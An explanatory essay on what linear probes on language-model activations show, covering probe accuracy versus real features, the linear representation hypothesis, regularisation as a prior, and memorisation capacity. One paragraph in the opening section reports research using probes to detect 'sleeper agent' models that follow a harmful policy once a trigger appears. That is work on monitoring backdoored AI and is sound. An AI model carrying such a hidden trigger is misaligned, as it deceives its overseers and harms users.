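# Do linear probes on neural activations read concepts or fit the probe's labels?

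## What is a linear probe, and what could its success mean?

A linear probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from a neural network's internal activity. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network holds at each stage of its computation, and to monitor a running network for signs of a particular behaviour. A probe that predicts its label well has found something in that activity, but not necessarily the concept that the label names, because a classifier with thousands of adjustable weights can arrive at the right answers in several ways.

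### How a probe works

A neural network is made of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each of its layers produces one list for every token of the input. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. In a mid-sized model, an activation has a few thousand entries, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions.

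Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. She collects a few thousand short statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and labels each one 1 for true or 0 for false. She runs them through the model and records the activation at the last token of some middle layer. The model stays frozen, meaning that nothing in the procedure changes its weights. What she trains is a separate function with one weight for each coordinate of the activation:

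p(y = 1 | x) = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the activation, w the list of weights, w·x the weighted sum and b a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. When w·x + b is 0, the probability is 0.5, and when it is 2, the probability is about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b to make the labels in the data as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The weights w define a direction in activation space. The points where w·x + b = 0 form a flat boundary, and the probe predicts "true" on one side and "false" on the other.

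She keeps some of the statements out of training and measures the probe's accuracy on these held-out statements. If accuracy is high, truth is decodable from the activations, meaning that a linear probe can predict it. Truth can be decodable even if the model doesn't use that information. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, credits Marks and Tegmark (2023) with a well-known result of this kind, a "truth direction" that separated true from false statements across several topics and datasets.

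### From thermometers to detectors

The name goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), a study of image classifiers. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer's activations without letting the probes affect the network, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error on held-out images fell almost without interruption from layer to layer, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block they measured.

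Alain and Bengio explained this by arguing that a network turns information into a more usable form, even though a layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layer before it. They compared a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout holds more information, but only the photograph would help a person recognize the danger in time to run away. A linear probe measures how usable a layer's information is to a simple linear classifier. They also noted that a probe with too many inputs might overfit, which would make its readings "entirely meaningless".

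Linguists and language-processing researchers took up the method at about the same time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes studies, mostly from 2016 to 2019, that tested whether a layer's activations revealed parts of speech, semantic roles or sentence length. Probes are now used more widely. *LPASS* (2025), which uses probes to find software vulnerabilities, lists earlier work that used them to study hallucination, code and general knowledge, and to reduce sycophancy (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear).

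Probes also serve as alarms. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the input and then follow a harmful policy. The experimenters wrote pairs of short exchanges in which a user asks whether the model is doing something dangerous, and the model answers yes in one and no in the other. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction. Scores along that direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC (the chance that a random triggered input scores higher than a random untriggered one) above 99%, although the pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the two kinds of input lay so far apart in activation space that many directions would have separated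 them. The result is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents dangerous intent, though the separation may be good enough for an alarm.

### Four explanations of high accuracy

If the truth probe scores 95% on held-out statements, the hoped-for explanation is that the model encodes truth as a feature, a property that the network itself represents, and that the probe reads this feature.

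The probe may instead read a property that correlates with truth in this dataset. If the researcher made her false statements by swapping in wrong countries, they pair names that seldom occur together, and a direction that tracks familiar pairings would do very well. Barez and colleagues note that a probe for part of speech may similarly pick up word frequency, which correlates with it. To catch this, the researcher needs statements in which truth and familiar pairings don't go together. "Paris is not in Japan," for example, is true but pairs names that seldom occur together. If the probe classifies such statements as false, it was reading the pairing. However, she can only test for correlates she has thought of.

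A third possibility is that the probe assembles the concept from other things the network encodes. The model might have one signal for a city matching its country and another for a sum being correct, with nothing that unites them. A linear probe can put weight on both and predict truth across the whole dataset, even though the generalisation exists only in w. This probe would pass the negation test if its component signals do. It should fail when she holds out an entire topic, such as chemistry, because nothing in its training led it to put weight on whatever signal handles chemistry. If a probe also does well on an untrained copy of the network, that too suggests the probe is assembling the concept, since the untrained network has learned no concepts. Alain and Bengio saw a hint of this in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, whose random layers reduced probe error from 8%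 to 2% before any training.

Finally, the probe may memorise its training data. If it has stored only the training statements, its accuracy on held-out statements will drop to chance and the researcher will notice. Memorised answers for each city are harder to detect. If "Lagos" occurs mostly in true statements in both the training and held-out sets, a probe that has learned one answer per city will score well on new statements about Lagos. Researchers can fix this by splitting the data by city, so that no city occurs in both sets. They can also give each city a random label and test whether the probe can learn those labels too. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

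A real probe can be a mixture of all four. Evidence against the other three explanations makes the feature explanation more likely, but passing every check above shows only that the probe's direction tracks truth closely. Testing whether the model relies on that direction requires altering the activation along it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

### The linear representation hypothesis

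The usual reason to expect a concept to lie along a straight line is the linear representation hypothesis. In the version that Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022, neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. The idea has roots in older work on word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025.

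The linear representation hypothesis has a strong form, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, and a weak form, in which some are. The strong form is almost certainly false, since several language models encode the days of the week in a circle, and one type of recurrent network encodes a token's position in concentric shells. The weak form has plenty of support, but it is nearly unfalsifiable, and evidence for one feature in one model is weak evidence for other features or models. The arguments are also somewhat circular. Barez and colleagues cite the success of linear probes as evidence for the weak form, while Lee and colleagues list dozens of papers that assume the hypothesis to justify linear tools, including probes.

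Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish two claims that are often confused. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present: x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a probe vector bᵢ such that bᵢ·x is close to zᵢ. Linear representation does not guarantee linear accessibility. When at most k features are active at once, the number of neurons needed to recover them grows roughly in proportion to k if any decoding method is allowed, but roughly in proportion to k² if the decoding must be linear.

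Even a flawless linear probe can also give a wrong idea of how the network represents a concept, because the probe vector may not point in the same direction as the feature it reads. For example, if a network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1) in a two-dimensional space, the probe that reads "cat" without interference from "happy" is (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from the "cat" direction. Adding this probe vector to an activation to make it more cat-like will also make it less happy.

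Linear probes are attractive because they find information that a neuron in the next layer could also read in one step, since a typical layer begins with a weighted sum of its inputs. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have to store some features in a linearly readable form because their parts communicate through linear maps. As evidence, they trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output stage with a nonlinear one. The network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. In the runs where the network happened to arrange its numbers in a circle, the linear probe succeeded too.

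Their theorem assumes features that a linear map can already decode, so it cannot show whether truth, or any other given concept, is one of them. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the linear structure to how models learn to predict the next token, not to their architecture. Lee and colleagues point out that its proofs cover only the last layer, whereas most probing is done on earlier layers.

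### Why a stronger probe gives weaker evidence

The more a probe can compute, the less its success shows about what the network had already computed. When a linear probe fails, a more flexible one, such as a small neural network, will often succeed. But activations preserve most of the information in the input, so a powerful enough probe could work out the answer from that information even if the network had not.

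Othello-GPT is a small model that learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Researchers first recovered the colours of the discs from its activations with nonlinear probes. Linear probes for black and white were only 62–75% accurate, according to Lee and colleagues, which looked like evidence that the network encoded the board nonlinearly. Then Nanda and colleagues (2023) changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, and linear probes reached 99%. A disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or yours and White is to move. A linear probe can't express that either-or rule because its boundary is flat, but a nonlinear probe can learn it. The network encoded discs as mine or yours, and the nonlinear probes themselves computed black and white from that.

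Restricting the probe to a weighted sum blocks that sort of contribution, but the probe can still add up separate signals or memorise. The restriction can also make the probe miss information that the network does use, as happened in the division experiment. Barez and colleagues therefore include "not encoded", when inferred from low accuracy, in their list of improper conclusions from probing.

### What "represents" adds to "decodable"

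*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) draws on philosophical work about representation to propose three testable criteria for when a language model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property.

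A successful probe establishes the information criterion. The information that activations h carry about a label Z is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H measures uncertainty. A probe's expected loss is at least H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z that remains once h is known. If true and false statements are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, so an expected loss of 0.2 bits means that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about truth. This result proves little because it holds whether the probe reads a feature or a correlate, and the text of the statement carries the information too.

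To test whether a model uses the information, Harding asks what happens when an experimenter removes it and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If the model's output gets worse, the model was using it. Nobody knows how the later layers extract the information, so she treats probes as stand-ins for them and requires that no plausible stand-in can recover the information after the intervention. This is another reason to prefer simple probes, because a probe that computes things the later layers could not is a poor stand-in. She also accepts that two properties may be so entangled that no intervention changes one without the other. It may then be indeterminate which of them the network represents. This could happen with a truth probe if another property correlates very closely with truth.

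Harding's criterion for misrepresentation involves correcting the activation. In Harding's example, the language model BERT might judge the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. If so, shifting the activation towards "noun" should raise the probability that BERT gives to the sentence being grammatical. The criterion is needed because merely carrying information leaves little room for error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses the example of smoke, which carries information about fire. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict notion, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so, which rules out false information.

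Two papers drop the misrepresentation criterion from this list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also objects to tying representation to a particular task, because that makes the resulting claims less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which is about probes for truth, considers misrepresentation redundant. It keeps accuracy and use and adds two criteria suited to beliefs. Coherence requires that a statement and its negation do not both come out true, and uniformity requires that truth be represented the same way across subjects. A truth probe that combined separate signals for geography and arithmetic could be accurate, and the model might well use both signals, but the probe would not meet the uniformity criterion.

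## What does a regularised probe assume about its weights?

When the researcher trains her truth probe, she looks for small weights that make her labels probable. Statisticians call the preference for small weights regularisation. It matters because an activation often has more coordinates than she has labelled statements, so many different weight vectors fit the labels equally well. The penalty on large weights then determines which of them she gets.

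Penalising the squared size of the weights is mathematically equivalent to assuming, before seeing any labels, that each weight comes from a bell curve centred on zero, and then picking the most probable weights given the labels. This doesn't make the probe the most probable account of how the network represents truth, because the derivation only compares possible weights for the probe, given the labels and the assumed bell curve.

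### From a prior to a penalty

For statement i, the probe computes a probability pᵢ = σ(w·xᵢ + b) that the statement is true. The model treats the label yᵢ as a coin toss that comes up 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 with probability 1 − pᵢ, which is a Bernoulli distribution. If the tosses are independent, the probability of all n labels is a product:

p(Y | X, w, b) = ∏ pᵢ^(yᵢ) (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − yᵢ)

X stands for all the activations and Y for all the labels. The exponents pick out pᵢ for true statements and 1 − pᵢ for false ones. As a function of the weights, this product is the likelihood. Its negative logarithm is the sum of the logistic losses ℓᵢ, one per statement. A statement's loss is 0.13 if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.88, and 2.1 if that probability is only 0.12.

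The prior is w ~ N(0, τ²I), so each weight independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The prior's density is proportional to exp(−‖w‖²/(2τ²)), where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The constant b usually has no penalty, which amounts to treating all values of b as equally plausible beforehand.

Bishop and Lasserre (2007), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, set out how to combine the two for any classifier of this kind. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of a weight vector is its likelihood times its prior density, divided by a constant, p(Y | X), that is the same for every weight vector. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

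−log p(w, b | X, Y) = Σ ℓᵢ + ‖w‖²/(2τ²) + constant

Dividing by n doesn't move the minimum, and it turns the total loss into an average:

(1/n) Σ ℓᵢ + (1/(2nτ²)) ‖w‖² + constant

This is the average logistic loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², with λ = 1/(nτ²). The weights that minimise the penalised loss are therefore those with the highest posterior density (the MAP estimate).

Software often sets the strength of the penalty through a parameter other than λ. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, *LogisticRegression* applies the L2 penalty (the squared one derived above) by default. The user controls it through C, the "inverse of regularization strength", which defaults to 1. The development version of scikit-learn replaces C with alpha = 1/C and defines the penalty in its objective as alpha/(2n) times ‖w‖². So λ = 1/(nC), and C is τ², the prior variance of each weight.

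Collecting more data leaves the prior unchanged if C is fixed, but tightens it if λ is fixed, because τ² = 1/(nλ). With λ = 0.0005, the prior variance is 1 for 2,000 statements and 0.1 for 20,000. In *RAPTOR*, a recipe for training probes on language models, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) chose λ using a training set and a separate validation set. They then refitted the probe on both sets together and reduced λ in proportion to the increase in sample size, which left the prior unchanged.

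A Laplace prior on the weights leads to an L1 penalty. The prior has a sharp peak at zero and a density proportional to exp(−|wⱼ|/s), so its negative logarithm is |wⱼ|/s plus a constant. Summing over the weights gives the penalty. In scikit-learn's L1 option, C equals the scale s, not a variance.

The L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. Moving a weight from zero to a small value ε adds ε/s to the penalty, so the weight stays at zero unless the move reduces the total loss on the training data by more than that. Under the L2 penalty, the same move adds only ε²/(2τ²), which is negligible for small ε, so nearly every weight ends up nonzero.

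### How confident a probe does the default prior expect?

With C = 1, about two thirds of the weights should lie between −1 and 1. A probe adds up thousands of weighted coordinates, so even modest weights can produce a large output. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2021) rewrites the prior over a probe's weights as a prior over its outputs, which is also useful here.

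Suppose each activation has 4,096 coordinates and the researcher standardises them by subtracting each coordinate's mean over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation. Each coordinate's average square is then 1, so a typical activation has a length of about √4,096 = 64. Set b to zero for simplicity. For a fixed activation x, the logit w·x (the number that σ converts into a probability) is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is also normal, with standard deviation τ‖x‖. With C = 1, that standard deviation is about 64 for a typical activation.

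The default prior implies, before any labels are seen, that the probe will give nearly every statement a probability close to 0 or 1. About 95% of statements should have a logit beyond ±4, which means a probability above 0.98 or below 0.02. Half should have a logit beyond ±43, where the probe's implied chance of being wrong is less than one in a quintillion.

A prior logit with a standard deviation of 2 puts about two thirds of the probabilities between 0.12 and 0.88. That standard deviation requires τ = 2/64, so C = 4/4,096, or about 0.001. The table gives other values for 2,000 statements and 4,096 standardised coordinates.

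| C = τ² | λ | Standard deviation of the prior logit | Share of logits beyond ±4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000005 | 640 | 99.5% |
| 1 | 0.0005 | 64 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 6.4 | 53% |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 2 | 5% |
| 0.0001 | 5 | 0.64 | almost none |

The fitted probe won't have logits of 64, because the penalty still pulls the weights towards zero and fitting the labels may require much smaller logits. But the default penalty restrains the probe very little. Suppose true statements are at +10 and false ones at −10 along some direction. With 2,000 statements and the default C = 1, the MAP estimate gives them logits of about ±10, or a probability of 0.99995 for the correct label. With C = 0.001, the logits are still about ±3.9, because 2,000 consistent labels outweigh even this stronger penalty.

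The default often lowers accuracy somewhat as well. Gao and colleagues compared C = 1 with a search over 100 values between 0.0001 and 100, using six language models and six datasets. At the best layer, the search raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but the gain depended heavily on the task. For Llama-3.1-8B, the search raised accuracy on a hate-speech dataset from 69.8% to 77.0%, while accuracy on a dataset about cities fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.5%.

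Choosing C by validation accuracy is good practice, but it weakens the Bayesian interpretation of the penalty. A prior is supposed to describe beliefs held before seeing the labels, and here the researcher has tried a hundred priors on labelled data and kept the one that predicted best. She doesn't have to believe any of them, because a penalty can be useful simply for improving predictions.

### The prior depends on the coordinates

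The prior N(0, τ²I) gives the same density to all weight vectors of the same length, whichever way they point, so it holds no information about which directions the network uses. The L1 penalty does depend on direction. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have length 1, but their absolute weights sum to 1 and 1.42, so L1 favours directions that line up with single coordinates. This is an assumption about the network, since the linear representation hypothesis allows a feature to lie along any direction, including one that spreads over thousands of coordinates.

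Rescaling the coordinates changes the L2 prior, although rotating them does not. Suppose two coordinates each separate true from false statements perfectly. Coordinate A is 10 for true statements and −10 for false ones, while coordinate B is 0.1 and −0.1. On the raw activations, a probe can reach logits of ±2 with a weight of 0.2 on A alone or 20 on B alone, but the penalty for using B is 10,000 times as large. The shortest weight vector that reaches any given logit points along (10, 0.1), which is almost exactly along A.

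After standardisation, both coordinates are ±1, and the shortest weight vector points along (1, 1). The researcher converts that probe to the original coordinates by dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation, as Gao and colleagues do, and gets (0.1, 10). This points almost exactly along B. The raw and standardised probes both classify every training example correctly, but their directions are 89 degrees apart.

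Gao and colleagues standardise so that a few high-variance coordinates don't dominate the choice of λ. That is a sensible reason, but the researcher's choice of preprocessing determined which of the two directions she got, and the labels can't show whether it is the right one to interpret.

Standardising doesn't remove correlations between coordinates, and these also affect how large a penalty the probe incurs for using a property. If a property moves 100 standardised coordinates by 1 each, a weight of 0.02 on each produces a logit of 2, and the weight vector has a squared length of only 0.04. If a property moves just one coordinate by 1, producing the same logit takes a weight of 2, with a squared length of 4.

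Whitening removes the correlations too, so that the activations vary equally in every direction. The squared length of the weights is then equal to the variance of the logits over the training data, and so the penalty falls on how spread out the probe's outputs are. In the original coordinates, this corresponds to the prior N(0, τ²Σ⁻¹), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This prior expects the largest weights along the directions in which the activations vary least. (With fewer examples than coordinates, Σ has no inverse, and the researcher has to drop some directions or adjust Σ first.)

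### One best point and many others that fit

The posterior is a distribution over all weight vectors, and the MAP estimate is only the point where its density is highest. Bishop and Lasserre give the full Bayesian prediction for a new activation x as an average over every possible probe, weighted by the posterior:

p(y | x, X, Y) = ∫ p(y | x, w, b) p(w, b | X, Y) dw db

This integral rarely has an exact solution. They describe approximating it with the MAP estimate when training data are plentiful, but 2,000 statements aren't plentiful data for 4,096 weights.

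The loss depends on w only through its products with the 2,000 training activations. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, at least 2,096 independent directions are perpendicular to all of those activations, so changing w along them doesn't affect the fit. The MAP estimate has zero weight in these directions, because any other value would increase the penalty without improving the fit. The posterior in these directions is the same as the prior. With C = 1, the part of a posterior draw that lies in these directions has a length of about 46, while the whole MAP estimate in the example with statements at ±10 has a length of about 1. A typical draw is therefore nearly perpendicular to the MAP estimate.

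The prior's density is highest at w = 0, yet virtually every vector drawn from it has a length close to 64. This is normal in high dimensions, because there is much more volume far from the centre than near it. Similarly, a sparse probe's MAP estimate under a Laplace prior has many weights at exactly zero, although a vector drawn from that prior, or from its posterior, has none.

The gap affects how much to trust the probe's confidence. Suppose 2.5% of a new activation's squared length lies in directions that the training activations didn't cover. With C = 1, that alone gives the activation's logit a posterior standard deviation of about 10. If the MAP logit is 4, the MAP probe gives a probability of 0.98, but averaging the probability over logits with mean 4 and standard deviation 10 gives about 0.65.

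Both methods usually choose the same label, so accuracy doesn't reveal the difference. The difference matters more to someone who wants to interpret the probe's direction. Adding any vector perpendicular to the training activations changes the MAP estimate's direction but not its predictions on the training data. The MAP estimate is chosen over these alternatives only because the prior gives shorter weight vectors higher probability.

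### What the posterior ranges over

Even if the researcher could compute the full posterior exactly, she would learn only how plausible each pair (w, b) is as a rule for predicting her labels from the activations. This wouldn't give her a probability that the network represents truth, because no value of (w, b) amounts to that claim, and Bayes' rule assigns probability only to hypotheses in the model.

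An argument by Minka (2005), in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*, helps to show what this model leaves out. Logistic regression is a discriminative model, one that gives the probability of a label for a given input and has nothing to predict about the inputs themselves. A generative model describes inputs and labels together. Minka's view is that a statistician should always model all the variables, and that a discriminative model is then a joint model with two separate sets of parameters:

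q(x, y | θ, θ′) = p(y | x, θ) p(x | θ′)

For a probe, θ is the pair (w, b), and θ′ describes how the network's activations are distributed. If the priors on θ and θ′ are independent, θ′ has no influence on the best θ. θ′ captures whatever the activations show about how the network organises information, but the researcher never estimates it when she trains a probe.

Lasserre, Bishop and Minka (2006), in *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models*, treat generative and discriminative models as different choices of prior. Bishop and Lasserre explain that independent priors on θ and θ′ give the discriminative model, a prior that forces them to be equal gives the generative one, and a prior that only favours similar values gives a model in between. They also show that unlabelled inputs have no effect in the discriminative case. If the researcher ran her network on a million more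 statements without labelling them, she might learn a lot about how its activations cluster, but the posterior over her probe's weights wouldn't change unless she used the new activations to standardise the old ones.

A generative probe would model the activations that true and false statements produce, for instance as two Gaussians with means μ₁ and μ₀ and a shared covariance Σ. Bayes' rule then gives a logit that is linear in the activation x, with weights Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). This has the same form as logistic regression, but its parameters describe the activations. It also matches the order of events, since the researcher picks a statement that is already true or false and the network then computes an activation. Logistic regression instead models the label given the activation, as if the truth of "Paris is in France" were random, with a probability that depended on the network's internal state.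 This does not harm its predictions, but it makes logistic regression a poor candidate for describing the network.

Generative models can also fail, because the shape they assume for the clouds can be wrong. Bishop and Lasserre demonstrated this by fitting a model that assumed round clouds to two horizontally stretched ones. Each cloud had 200 points, only two of them labelled. The purely generative version's boundary was at right angles to the correct one. The purely discriminative version did not capture the stretching, which was visible only in the unlabelled points, and a mixture of the two did best. Even a generative probe with correct assumptions would not settle the question about truth, because a correlate such as familiar pairings could separate the two clouds just as well.

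Two networks could produce identical activations on the researcher's 2,000 statements. One computes whether a statement is true, and its later layers use the result. The other responds to familiar pairings of names, which happen to match the labels in her dataset, and its later layers don't use the signal. The posterior over w is the same for both networks because X and Y are the only data it depends on. More labels of the same kind won't distinguish the networks, and neither will a better approximation to the posterior. To tell them apart, she needs her negated statements or an intervention on the activations.

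She can still count a good fit as evidence that the network represents truth, but she has to judge how likely a probe would be to fit this well if the network had a truth feature, and how likely if it didn't. The probe's prior and posterior don't contain those two probabilities. Immer and colleagues widen the set of hypotheses by comparing pairings of a representation with a type of probe, but those hypotheses are also about how well each pairing predicts labels.

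### Why small weights might still find a feature

A defender of the probe can accept all of this and still argue that the penalty helps. If networks encode concepts as single, strong directions, a short weight vector that fits the labels is more likely than a long one to lie along one of those directions.

For example, suppose a network has a truth feature that puts every true statement at +10 and every false one at −10 along one direction. Suppose it also has 25 topic signals, one for each topic in the dataset, that do the same along their own perpendicular directions, but only for statements on their topic. A probe that uses the shared feature can reach logits of ±2 with a single weight of 0.2, so its weight vector has a squared length of 0.04. A probe that uses only the topic signals needs a weight of 0.2 on all 25, which gives a squared length of 1 and a penalty 25 times as large. If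 the probe can use both and the topics are equally common, about 96% of each logit in the MAP estimate comes from the shared feature.

So the penalty discourages the probe from piecing a concept together and, for the same reason, from memorising individual statements. This is the strongest argument for reading a regularised probe as a feature detector, and a reason for researchers to record how large the weights had to be as well as how accurate the probe was.

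The reply assumes, however, that the distribution of activations is informative about which direction predicts the label, and the probe does not test this. In Minka's terms, the assumption ties θ to θ′, which the standard prior treats as independent. It needs support from other evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, and it has to hold for the concept in question. "Strong" also has to mean strong in the coordinates that the researcher happened to use. In the example with coordinates A and B, standardising alone moved the probe from one to the other.

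The preference for strong directions also applies regardless of what they encode. Suppose the familiarity of a pairing moves the activations by ±20 along its own direction, twice as far as truth does, and the two properties agree on every training statement. The shortest weight vector then takes 80% of each logit from familiarity and 20% from truth. That probe would classify "Paris is not in Japan" as false because the pairing of Paris with Japan is unfamiliar.

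## Can a regularised linear probe memorise arbitrary labels?

A regularised linear probe can memorise arbitrary labels if it has enough weights for the number of training examples and the activations vary in enough directions. Suppose the researcher replaces her truth labels with a coin toss for each statement. A linear probe with the default penalty can still learn to reproduce the tosses, even though they have nothing to do with the network. High accuracy on the training statements is therefore very weak evidence that the probe has found truth, and the strength of her evidence depends almost entirely on which statements she tests it on.

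### How many labellings can a flat boundary separate?

Labelled points are linearly separable if some flat boundary has every 1 on one side and every 0 on the other. The four corners of a square have 16 possible labellings, and a straight line can separate 14 of them. In the two exceptions, opposite corners have the same label and neighbouring corners have different labels. A linear probe for black and white discs in Othello-GPT could not express this same either-or pattern.

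The information theorist Thomas Cover published a general formula in 1965. It applies to points in general position, which in the plane means that no three lie on a line, and in higher dimensions rules out similar coincidences. If a probe has D adjustable numbers (its weights plus the constant b), the number of separable labellings of n points is

C(n, D) = 2 × Σ (n−1 choose k), with k running from 0 to D − 1

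For the square, n = 4 and D = 3, so the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the first n points stays separable with at least one label for the new point. It stays separable with both labels if a separating boundary can pass through the new point, because shifting the boundary slightly then puts the point on either side. Requiring the boundary to pass through the point leaves one fewer adjustable number, so this is possible for C(n, D−1) of the labellings. Hence C(n+1, D) = C(n, D) + C(n, D−1), and applying this repeatedly gives the formula.

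The fraction of labellings that are separable equals the chance that n − 1 fair coin tosses produce at most D − 1 heads. A probe on 4,096 coordinates has D = 4,097, so it can separate any labelling of up to 4,097 points and exactly half the labellings of 8,194 points. The separable fraction falls abruptly around that number, from 98.5% at 8,000 points to about 1% at 8,400. Cover (1964) summed this up in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* as a capacity of two random patterns per weight.

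Cover also asked when a perfect fit to the training points determines the label of a new point. With 2,000 training statements it never does, because the probe can separate any labelling of 2,001 points. For any new statement, some perfectly fitting boundaries classify it as true and others as false. In practice, it helps that points of the same class often cluster and that some training methods place the boundary midway between the classes, but Cover deliberately left both factors out of his analysis.

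General position is a strong assumption for activations. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) argue in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that it usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures. They split such data into components and show that the capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component spans. For example, if all the activations lay in a 500-dimensional subspace, the capacity would be about 1,000 random labels, however many coordinates each activation had.

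### Why the weights diverge without a penalty

Suppose a probe separates the training data with logits of ±5, for an average loss of 0.0067. Doubling all its weights makes the logits ±10 and reduces the loss to 0.000045. Each further doubling reduces the loss again, but it never reaches zero, so no finite set of weights minimises it. In statistical terms, the maximum likelihood estimate (the weights that make the labels most probable, without any prior) does not exist. A penalty on ‖w‖² restores a finite minimum because increasing the weights eventually adds more to the penalty than it removes from the loss.

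The maximum likelihood estimate exists only if the classes overlap, so that every boundary misclassifies at least one example. Candès and Sur (2018) showed in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* that, for Gaussian inputs, whether to expect overlap depends on the ratio of coordinates to examples. When the labels are balanced and unrelated to the inputs, the classes almost certainly overlap below a ratio of 1/2 and are almost certainly separable above it, which agrees with Cover.

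Unbalanced labels are easier to separate. If 90% of the labels are the same, the threshold falls to 0.255, so a probe on 4,096 coordinates can typically fit about 16,000 random labels perfectly. This matters for alarms that look for rare behaviour. The threshold falls further when the labels depend on the inputs, and approaches zero as that dependence grows. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to other elliptical distributions, including some with heavier tails than the Gaussian.

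Candès and Sur also show that correlations between coordinates don't affect separability, provided the inputs still vary in every direction. A direction with a millionth of the variance of another is just as useful for separating the data, because the probe can give it a weight a thousand times as large. A regularisation penalty discourages such large weights.

### What memorising costs under the prior

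We can test whether the prior prevents memorisation on 1,000 random activations with 4,096 coordinates each. Each coordinate is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A fair coin toss decides whether each label yᵢ is +1 or −1, and b is fixed at zero. The prior has τ = 1, the scikit-learn default.

The shortest weight vector that gives every example a logit of exactly yᵢ is w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, where each row of X is an activation. Its squared length is yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. The products of different labels average to zero because the tosses are independent, which leaves the sum of the diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. Each diagonal entry is 1 divided by the squared length of the part of one activation that is perpendicular to the other 999. On average the entry is 1/(d − n − 1), so

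‖w‖² ≈ n/(d − n − 1) = 1,000/3,095 ≈ 0.32

Multiplying w by 5 gives every example a logit of 5 on the correct side and multiplies the squared length by 25, to about 8.1. The log prior density falls by half of that, or 4 nats. (A nat is a unit of log probability, and losing one divides a probability by about 2.7.)

With all weights at zero, the probe gives each label a probability of 1/2, and the total loss is 1,000 × ln 2 = 693 nats. If the probe memorises all the coin tosses with logits of ±5, the loss is 6.7 nats. Memorising them therefore raises the log likelihood by 686 nats and lowers the log prior by 4 nats.

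The MAP estimate fits the labels slightly better, with logits of about ±6.2 and a probability of 0.998 for the typical label. Memorising 1,000 labels requires a weight vector with a squared length of about 12, while a typical draw from the prior has a squared length of about 4,096.

Increasing the penalty makes the probe less confident but hardly less accurate on its training data, because accuracy depends only on the sign of each logit. Under an extremely strong penalty, w becomes a tiny multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. Each example's own term moves its logit toward its label by an amount proportional to 4,096, while the other 999 terms add noise with a standard deviation of about 2,023 on the same scale. The probe therefore still predicts about 98% of the coin-toss labels correctly.

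This is consistent with the argument that a penalty favours strong features. A truth feature at ±10 would produce logits of ±5 with a penalty of only 0.125 nats, so training would favour it over memorising. But this 4-nat difference in penalty matters only if a feature fits the labels about as well as memorising does; otherwise, the probe memorises them.

Real activations are harder to use for memorising, because a few directions often hold much of the variance. Suppose the researcher's standardised activations have 90% of their variance in 96 directions, with the rest spread evenly over the other 4,000. Those 96 directions are too few to fit 1,000 random labels, so the probe must put larger weights on the others, which each have a variance of about 0.1. The penalty for logits of ±5 is now about 36 nats, nine times as much as before but still far less than 686.

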